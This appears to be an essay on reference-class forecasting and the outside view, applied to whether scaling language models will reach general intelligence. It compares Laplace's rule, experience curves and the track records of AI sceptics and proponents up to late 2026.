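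The expert had answered the same question twice. The short estimate came from the inside view, which means thinking about the plan, the people and the obstacles of the case at hand. The long one came from the outside view, which means forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases, called the reference class.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people taking the inside view tend to underestimate costs and completion times. Knowing about this tendency doesn't correct it, but being reminded of how other people have done helps somewhat. In one study, new students expected on average to do better than 84 per cent of their peers. Another group, who first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave ratings that were 20 per cent lower.

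Flyvbjerg applied the idea to transport. Rail projects cost an average of 44.7 per cent more than forecast and carried about half the expected passengers, and cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. He attributes the errors to planners being too optimistic and skewing their figures to win funding. Basing forecasts on finished projects avoids both problems. When planners estimated that a proposed Edinburgh tram line would cost £320 million, adjusting for overruns on similar projects raised the figure to £400 million, which still left a 20 per cent risk of an overrun, according to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013).

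AI companies are hopeful and need funding, so there is a good case for taking the outside view of their promises. But Flyvbjerg concedes that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Both problems apply to predicting whether a language model will reach general intelligence, which is close to the worst case for the method.

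### One case, many classes

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will have a heart attack within ten years. The rate is high among smokers and low among marathon runners. The obvious class is smokers who run marathons, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who gave it its classic treatment in the 1940s, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That doesn't settle the insurer's case of a marathon runner who smokes, because neither group falls within the other. For such cases, he advised collecting more data on people who belong to both.

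In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek separates two questions. The first is which figure is the man's real probability. Hájek thinks this question goes away once people accept that every probability is conditional. On his view, the man has one chance given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and no further fact makes either the true one. The second question is which figure the insurer should act on, and Hájek concedes that this one remains.

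It is hard to choose one reference class for language model scaling because it fits several. It is an AI project that promises general intelligence, and all of those have failed so far. It is also a use of neural networks, many of which have succeeded, and a technology with a measured rate of improvement. It is the only project that fits all three classes, so we can't collect more data on that combination.

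People also use "outside view" to mean many other things. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists the things he has heard it applied to, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey of experts and distrusting anything that resembles science fiction. One well-known forecasting model appeared both on this list and on his list of inside views. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. He worries that the good record of reference class forecasting on things like railways leads people to trust methods that have no such record.

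Some readers replied that the phrase still marks a useful distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. That seems right, but the worry remains. Williams's "default scepticism" about superintelligence starts from the idea that crazy things rarely happen, which is a sensible prior, but nobody has counted the crazy things. Kokotajlo would also call the comparison with Cyc an analogy, which he defines as a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and looser similarities. An analogy can still be informative, but it doesn't have the authority of a reference class made up of hundreds of finished railways.

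### Four failures and no success

Four earlier bets failed to reach general intelligence: early logic-based AI, expert systems, Cyc, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan announced in 1981 to build intelligent computers. Dividing successes by attempts gives a zero chance of success, which can't be right, since it would make any first success impossible.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction for such cases:

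chance of success next time = (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the added numbers as two imaginary attempts, one successful and one failed, which represent the knowledge that both outcomes are possible. More formally, Laplace assumed that the unknown success rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then updated on the results. After four failures and no successes, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 17 per cent.

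The figure changes with what one counts.

| What goes into the count | Successes | Failures | Chance for the next bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every program that somebody thought would lead to general intelligence, supposing there were 20 | 0 | 20 | 4.5% |
| The four bets above | 0 | 4 | 17% |
| The same without expert systems, which mostly promised competence in one field | 0 | 3 | 20% |
| All four as a single bet on written rules and logic | 0 | 1 | 33% |
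| The four bets, plus computation's wins in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The last row is a little misleading because it counts success at one task as success at general intelligence. But the other rows are all defensible, and they differ by a factor of seven.

A more serious fault is that the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success before any attempts have been made. Epoch AI points out that if the scientists at Dartmouth in 1956 had applied it to years instead of bets, they would have put the chance of general intelligence at 50 per cent within a year and 91 per cent within ten. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* warns that such rules do especially badly when success ought to take a long time and the record is still short. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* suggests starting from a lower chance, based on other reference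 classes or common sense.

If the starting chance is 1 in X, the usual version of this repair lowers it to 1 in (X + 4) after four failures. If X is 2, the chance falls from 50 per cent to 17. If X is 20, it falls from 5 per cent to 4.2, and if X is 100, from 1 per cent to 0.96. So the four failures matter a lot only to someone who began by giving general intelligence about an even chance. For everyone else, the answer depends mainly on the starting chance, which the history of AI bets doesn't supply.

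*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most thorough attempt to find a fair reference class. Davidson treats each year since 1956 as a failed attempt to build a machine that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. Laplace's rule then gives a 20 per cent chance of success by 2036. To better estimate the chance of success in the first year, he looked at other ambitious technologies, inventions that transformed work, and mathematical conjectures that took a long time to prove. He settled on about 1 in 300, which gives a 4 per cent chance by 2036.

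Davidson also tried treating each 1 per cent increase in the compute behind the largest AI system as an attempt, instead of each year. This raises the central estimate to 15 per cent, because compute was growing so fast that the years to 2036 would contain many attempts. His results range from 1 to 28 per cent, depending on the choices. His overall figure is 8 per cent, based on weights he says he set by intuition.

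All these methods ignore how well the machines work. By the end of 2026 the number of failed years had risen from 64 to 70, so Laplace's rule gives about 12 per cent for 2036, down from 20. In those six years, language models went from GPT-3 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A forecast that falls by more than a third over such a period is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but anyone who knows more should adjust it.

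### Adding what is new

The usual way to add evidence is to convert the chance of success to odds (1 in 6 becomes 1 to 5) and multiply them by how many times more likely the evidence is if the bet succeeds than if it fails.

If a bet that eventually succeeds is three times as likely to have a reliable curve like the scaling laws as a bet that eventually fails, the odds of 1 to 5 become 3 to 5, and the chance of success rises from 17 per cent to about 38. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody can measure the factor of three, because no bet on general intelligence has succeeded that could be compared with the failures. Someone who thinks that failing bets have good curves almost as often might choose a factor of 1.2, which gives 19 per cent, and an enthusiast might choose 10, which gives 67.

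Smooth curves and broad transfer probably aren't independent, because a method that learns from huge amounts of varied data tends to produce both. Someone who has seen the curve should already half expect the transfer. Broad transfer might also be three times as likely in a successful bet, but multiplying again to get odds of 9 to 5, or 64 per cent, would be right only if the two features were independent, both among bets that succeed and among bets that fail.

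Suppose that among bets with a good curve, 90 per cent of those that succeed and 75 per cent of those that fail also show transfer. Transfer then multiplies the odds of success by only 0.9/0.75, or 1.2. The odds become 3.6 to 5, and the chance of success is 42 per cent instead of 64.

Sceptics can also double-count evidence. If a model is thrown off by irrelevant details and fails at unfamiliar tasks, they may count these as two separate points against the method, when both may come from one weakness. Double counting is harder to spot when it involves the choice of reference class. Someone who puts language models in a class of learning methods because they learn from data has already used that fact, and can't use it again to adjust the odds.

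### AI's own record

The most natural reference class is the one in Laplace's example, earlier AI methods that people expected to reach general intelligence. These methods had the same goal as language model scaling and involved some of the same institutions, and all of them failed.

The reference class is smaller than it seems. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed histories of AI and the original forecasts on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, concludes that hopes of human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about useful programs for narrow jobs. Even near the peak, opinion was divided. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level systems within 20 years and 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50.

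Some of the famous quotations are also weaker evidence than their reputation suggests. Minsky's forecast of a machine with average human intelligence in the 1970s comes from a 1970 article in *Life*, and he denied having said it. Simon's 1960 forecast allowed twenty years, not ten, and he expected people to keep an advantage in work that involved rough surroundings or face-to-face contact. Neither man was especially cautious, but quotations like these need checking before anyone counts them in a reference class.

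A reference class with no successes also can't show what separates success from failure. Attempts at powered flight had all failed too until December 1903, just as every attempt to build a perpetual motion machine has failed to this day. Before 1903, someone would have needed to know something about engines and energy to tell the two apart, because counting failures would have given the same result for both.

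### Learning methods that improved with compute

Proponents of scaling prefer a reference class whose members work more like language models. Sutton's examples include speech recognition, computer vision and Go, three fields in which learning methods succeeded. With three successes and no failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 per cent, that the next such bet succeeds.

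That number is far too high, because people remember these cases for having succeeded. Lenat built AM and EURISKO to make discoveries by themselves, and both stalled. Adding them gives 4/7, or 57 per cent. A proponent could exclude them because extra computation didn't keep them improving. This is fair if the proponent applies the test at the same stage in every case, by selecting the methods that were still improving after several years and then looking at what became of them, rather than excluding a method once it has failed.

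The main weakness is that each of these methods succeeded at a single task. Their successes make it likely that a learning method that is improving with compute will eventually beat hand-built rivals at the task it trains on, as language models have done many times. But the 80 per cent and 17 per cent figures apply to different questions.

### Technologies with measured curves

Scaling laws are measured curves, and many older technologies have them too. Researchers have tested how well those older curves predict the future, using far more cases than there are in the history of AI.

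Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the costs and production of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each one they pretended to stand at some past date, fitted a formula to the data up to then, and compared its forecast with what happened. Two of the formulas were:

- Moore's law, in a general form: cost = B × e^(−mt), where t is time. Cost falls by the same percentage every year.
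- Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w), where x is the total number of units ever made. Cost falls by the same percentage every time that total doubles. If w is 0.32, for instance, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20 per cent.

Wright's law forecast costs best, with Moore's law close behind. They perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost = B × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m equal to wg. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether costs fall because companies make more or because time passes. It is similarly hard to tell from METR's time horizons whether models improve because of scale or better methods.

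Nagy and colleagues dropped a more complicated formula that combined the two laws because it forecast badly, even though it fitted past data well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when one of the simple laws forecasts too high or too low, the other usually does too, so agreement between them adds little evidence that a forecast is right.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust such forecasts. They assume that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. The average squared error then grows roughly in proportion to

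τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the forecast. With five changes, this is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error, in logarithms, is about three times as large. They checked the pattern on more than 6,000 forecasts. Trends did sometimes break, but not so often or so badly that forecasting became useless, and at long horizons progress was only slightly slower than predicted.

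This is the best evidence in the whole dispute for trusting a curve a few years ahead. It has limits, however. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13 that showed no significant improvement over the full period. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it could remove technologies that improved for a while and then stopped, which are the ones a sceptic would most like to see. (One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which got more expensive.)

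Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. DNA sequencing improved fastest in the data, with its cost falling by a little over half each year. METR's time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, nearly three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough because a time horizon isn't a cost, but it suggests that forecasts of time horizons have wide margins of error.

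A deeper limit of this reference class is that each curve tracks the unit cost of the same thing over time. Transistors became cheaper, but the trend didn't depend on their becoming a different kind of thing. The class supports a forecast that loss will keep falling with scale, or that time horizons will keep growing for some years, but it is no evidence about whether further scaling will produce general intelligence.

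### Steam

*Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (Brooks, 2026) compares AI with technologies that changed the world and then gave way to others, using steam as its example. Steam engines began pumping water out of coal mines in 1712. More than fifty years later, a more efficient design could drive factories. Railways followed, then ships that could cross an ocean at a profit, and in 1884 the turbine, which made electricity.

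Around 1900, people stopped finding new uses for steam power. Steam cars lost to petrol cars, and steam was the wrong technology for aeroplanes, though it still generates much of the world's electricity. Brooks thinks that people may also stop finding new uses for neural networks and reinforcement learning after their present string of successes. "When? We do not know," he writes. Since new technologies take decades to become practical, he wants researchers to work on successors now.

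The claim that every past technology eventually gave way to another is hard to dispute, but it doesn't distinguish technologies that reached their goal from those that never did. Steam power was used for two centuries before it was replaced, and it did far more than pump out mines. Language models could also reach general intelligence and then be replaced by something better, perhaps something they helped design.

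Steam failed in the air because a boiler and its water are heavy, not because the technology was old. That weight matters a great deal in an aeroplane but hardly at all in a power station. An engineer in 1880 who knew what a boiler weighed could have made a better forecast about flight than one who knew only how long steam had been successful.

### Every curve flattens

Sceptics also object that exponential growth never lasts. They expect AI's growth to follow an S-shaped curve, like that of bacteria in a dish, which double in number until the food runs out.

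They are almost certainly right that the curves will flatten at some point. The formula for loss has its floor built in. But this doesn't say when, and the date is what matters. On the standard S-shaped curve, called the logistic, the growth rate at any moment is

k × (1 − x/C)

where x is the present level, C is the ceiling and k is the growth rate with no ceiling in sight. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth has slowed by 1 per cent. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, it has slowed by 10 per cent, which would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to 4. Measurements as noisy as METR's would hardly show the difference.

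A curve that still looks exponential gives proponents poor evidence that the ceiling is far away. The existence of a ceiling doesn't help sceptics much either, because its height matters more. Suppose that time horizons stand at one working week and the ceiling is a hundred times higher. At the recent pace, they would reach half the ceiling in about two years, and a model could then do a software project that takes a person a year. The curve would flatten as the sceptics predicted, but only after most of the consequences had arrived. If the ceiling were only three times higher, time horizons would level off at about three working weeks, and the sceptics would be right about the limits that matter in practice.

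Choosing between these requires knowing what sets the ceiling, such as the supply of checkable problems or the cost of computers. We can't learn that from the general rule that curves flatten.

### Causes instead of labels

A reference class works when its members share the causes of the outcome. Flyvbjerg notes that concert halls, dams and computer systems run into the same forecasting problems as railways. These projects are physically very different, but the people who planned them were all hopeful and competing for funds. The word "AI" is a poor guide to which projects belong together, because projects that share the label may have succeeded or failed for different reasons.

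Different questions about language models need different reference classes. If the question is whether to believe a company's date for general intelligence, the class should include Lenat and the planners of tram lines, because hope and the need for money distort dates whatever the method. Sceptics have good reason to doubt such dates. If the question is whether scaling will stop producing improvements, the builders' hopes are irrelevant, and the class should contain methods that faced the same obstacles, whether or not anyone called them AI.

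People can pick causes of failure to suit the conclusion they want. Cyc, for example, depended on human knowledge, and people had to type that knowledge in. A sceptic can blame its failure on the dependence, which language models share and which makes them seem likely to fail too, while a proponent can blame the typing, which language models don't need.

Neither dependence on human examples nor hand-entered knowledge is enough to make a method fail. The first AlphaGo depended on human games and XCON's rules were typed in, yet both succeeded. Each had only one field to master, whereas Cyc had to cover everything, and each new area kept needing more human work. A better candidate for the cause of failure is therefore that the human work needed to add a field never fell far enough.

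This version is somewhat protected against wishful thinking because it explains successes as well as failures, and because engineers were already complaining about the effort of getting knowledge into programs around 1980, long before anyone had a stake in language models. It also commits both sides to measuring the expert hours each new field takes. If those hours fall steadily, language models belong with the methods that escaped the bottleneck. If they stay level, the comparison with Cyc is fair.

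Some freedom to choose a reference class will always remain, because with so few cases more than one cause can pass the test. Some proposed causes have no past cases at all. LeCun, for example, argues that the physical world, unlike a vocabulary, has no finite list of next events. None of the earlier bets tried to learn about the world by predicting text, so they can't show whether he is right, and people have to argue about how the models work instead.

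## How sceptics' and proponents' forecasts have turned out

Sceptics and proponents have forecast AI's progress for decades, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. Their record tests how well people reason about AI, whereas a reference class of past AI projects shows only how those projects ended. If one way of reasoning has clearly produced more accurate forecasts than the others, its conclusions about language models deserve more weight.

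### One peak of hype

Muehlhauser's study found only one great peak of hope for human-level AI, before about 1973, which doesn't support the claim sceptics often make that AI researchers have repeatedly been too optimistic. The collection of forecasts he used has only three dates for human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992. All three came from extrapolating computer power and had little to do with expert systems. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the expert systems boom, to warn colleagues against overclaiming. By this account, Lenat's missed dates for Cyc were unusual for their time.

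The early optimists' forecasts were far too early. In 1957 Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would start designing ever better machines in about 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, sixteen years later than his first date.

The collection is a poor sample of expert opinion, though, because 46 of its 65 forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (5), futurists who mostly knew one another in the 1990s (18), and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012 (23).

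Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have found the sceptics of the time convincing. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that a theorem about the limits of formal logic ruled out machine intelligence, but the same argument would seem to rule out intelligent brains. Muehlhauser thinks the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was largely correct in his 1965 report on AI, and for roughly the right reasons.

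Dreyfus was right about programs built from explicit rules and symbols, so his success doesn't carry over to neural networks. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was also right to doubt the methods of the day, but he suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns might take a different kind of computer, in which groups of components work together and no single one has a simple job. That description fits a neural network reasonably well.

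### The 2022 tournament

Comparing forecasts is fairer when everyone answers the same questions in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known answers. Some participants were experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

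Four of the 38 were about what AI systems could do. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
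| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters and domain experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament had both expected this to take much longer, and the superforecasters were less accurate. Superforecasters are known for starting from the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out, so this is some evidence that the outside view has worked badly for AI.

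It is hard to say how much these results favour the experts. For someone who had trusted both groups equally, the Olympiad result alone would shift the odds to nearly 4 to 1 in favour of the experts (8.6/2.3). Multiplying across all four questions gives about 65 to 1. But all four depend largely on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one test than to four independent ones.

The participants were too optimistic about the cost of clean hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air, so they weren't overly cautious about technology in general. The experts' forecasts on both topics were less accurate than the superforecasters', but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

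Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This result gives only limited support for extrapolating AI trends, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The rule does well on such questions whether or not it works for AI.

### A scenario written in 2021

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote an imaginary history of 2022, then wrote each later year through 2026 as if the previous years had happened as he described.

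In his story, people enjoy the chatbots of 2022 but intellectuals consider them shallow. By 2023 the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and the hype is "insane". In 2025 making models bigger is no longer fashionable, and developers work on letting them run longer before they answer. AI assistants finally do useful economic work in 2026 and investors go crazy about them, but world economic growth hasn't sped up.

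The 2025 entry matters most for the dispute about scaling because in it a proponent predicted the turn to long reasoning four years in advance. This counts against a possible sceptical argument that companies made the change only because pretraining had disappointed them.

Kokotajlo also got plenty wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that he expected America to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in 2022. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he admitted that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories and had wrongly expected developers to train assistants on video games. His biggest miss was his forecast that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would split the internet into separate territories,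 each with its own software. He now thinks he was probably wrong about this, though he isn't sure that an outsider could tell.

Kokotajlo says he asked what the obvious next step was for existing technology, and that he was lucky with the exact years. Luck is hard to rule out when people single out a forecast afterwards. If 100 people write scenarios and each has a 5 per cent chance of being this accurate, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent. In his defence, he challenged future critics to produce a scenario from 2021 that was as detailed as his and more accurate.

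### Marcus's wall and Marcus's bets

In a 2022 essay, Marcus suggested that deep learning might be approaching a wall. According to his summary in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, he expressed doubts about scale and reliability, and claimed that models have trouble understanding a whole in terms of its parts, that hallucination would continue and that misinformation was unsolved.

Much of Marcus's essay still looks right, but its claims, as he summarises them, include no numbers or dates. "Hallucinations are not going away" would be true even if the rate fell by 99 per cent. Anyone who read the title as a forecast that progress was about to stall was badly misled. Marcus has conceded that he didn't anticipate in the essay how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work.

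To his credit, Marcus has since made forecasts that people can check. By his own count, 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct. He also forecast that general intelligence would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 either. But people who expect it in 2032 would make the same forecast, so if it comes true, that won't show whether he or they are right. Kokotajlo, for example, said in 2025 that general intelligence would probably take five to ten years.

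Bets are useful because they require a disagreement. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged Musk over the future of AI. At the end of 2024 Marcus found a taker for a smaller bet in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, including these:

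- follow a new film's plot, characters and jokes
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert
- turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
- write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, with little or no human involvement

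Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have bet on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000, so he needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning (20/22) to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

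Marcus wins if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, so he would win even if it did seven perfectly but failed the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. A win for Brundage would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but Marcus could win only because AI can't yet match the very best people working alone.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that it isn't general intelligence, because a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months. The proof would probably also fail the bet's condition on human involvement.

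Another sceptic, the mathematician Daniel Litt, has already lost his bet. In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu bet him that within five years AI could write number theory papers good enough for the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, at a cost of at most $100,000 each. Litt gave him odds of 3 to 1. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt had conceded by August 2026, more than three and a half years before the deadline.

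### No earlier than

Brooks has the longest public record of scored forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he has promised to review them every year until 2050. In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up pretty well but were slightly too optimistic overall. He finds this ironic because he thinks many readers in 2018 took him for a pessimist.

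Many of Brooks's predictions give a year before which something will not happen. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled several of these early. One was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to double that number in 2026. Another was that no robot would deliver packages from a van to inside the front door before 2028, and Brooks has not yet seen even a plausible demonstration.

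A prediction that a robot will arrive no earlier than a given date is correct whether the robot arrives soon after that date, decades later or never. Brooks's record is therefore good evidence that companies promise physical machines sooner than they can deliver them, but little evidence of how long the machines will take.

Brooks's record is even less informative about language models. He predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published the key ideas. He was right on both counts, but he admits that he had no idea it would be language models. He also expected a conversational agent with long-term context to be in use by 2025, and he later judged this too optimistic because today's models still lack that kind of memory.

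### Loud forecasts

The best-known forecasts from company leaders have done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of "the loudest" predictions about AI. By September 2026 five had been settled, and four of those were wrong. The correct one predicted the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had thought almost impossible. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor also found that most of the forecasts she had collected about 2025 overestimated AI.

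The tournament seems to show the opposite, that people underestimate AI. The difference probably comes from how the forecasts were collected. The tournament put the same questions to everyone, including people with no strong view. The lists contain forecasts that somebody noticed, and Taylor points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. This selection makes proponents look reckless, though a different one, such as Kokotajlo's scenario alone, would make them look remarkably accurate.

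### Ability, use and replacement

People often say that AI's abilities grow faster than expected while its effects on the economy come more slowly. The first five forecasts in the table are about ability, and the rest are about use.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false | Too fast | Taylor |
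| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | None did; Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | Too fast | Taylor |
| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025 | Models work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 | Time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026 | About right | Taylor |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "Very small discoveries" in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | Major theorems in 2026 | Too slow | Taylor |
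| Daniel Litt, 2025 | 3 to 1 against top-journal mathematics by 2030 | Conceded by August 2026 | Too slow | Be Giant |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Radiologists obsolete by 2021 | False | Too fast | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within six months | False | Too fast | Taylor |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Judged a miss | Too fast | AI Forecast Ledger |
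| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | Hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026 | More than a billion | Too slow | Collier |

Some forecasts of AI's abilities were too high and others too low. McLau's was off by less than a year, and OpenAI underestimated what AI would do in mathematics, even though its leaders have a reputation for hype.

Forecasts that AI would replace workers came far too early, but revenue and the number of users grew faster than even Kokotajlo expected. His later scenario, AI 2027, came out in 2025. According to a reply from the AI 2027 side on Second Thoughts, progress by early 2026 was 17 per cent slower than the scenario had forecast, while revenue was ahead of the forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that general-purpose agents were slow to gain wide use in 2025, as the scenario had predicted, while coding tools took off.

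Chatbots have spread faster than they have replaced workers, plausibly because anyone can start using one today for the parts of a job it does well, while replacing a radiologist means doing the whole job. Sceptics have been mostly right about job replacement and robots, but that doesn't make them right about what the models can do.

### Where opinion stands in late 2026

AI's advances in mathematics have changed some minds. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a November essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

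Ege Erdil, who helped refit the Chinchilla formula, has changed his forecasts much less. In 2025 he gave about a 30 per cent chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029.

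Erdil and Patel disagree mainly about how well AI's progress in mathematics predicts its progress in other work. Erdil can cite Epoch AI's test in October, in which models with plenty of computing power failed to match a recent training method developed by humans. Patel can reply that in 2022 most forecasters would have said much the same about mathematics.

The recent record only modestly favours Patel's side. Nearly all of it covers one run of progress lasting about five years, when any optimist would have done well, though optimists did terribly in the 1960s. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people's accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so having been right about 2025 may be a poor guide to who is right about 2040.

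More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the domain experts gave it 9 per cent.
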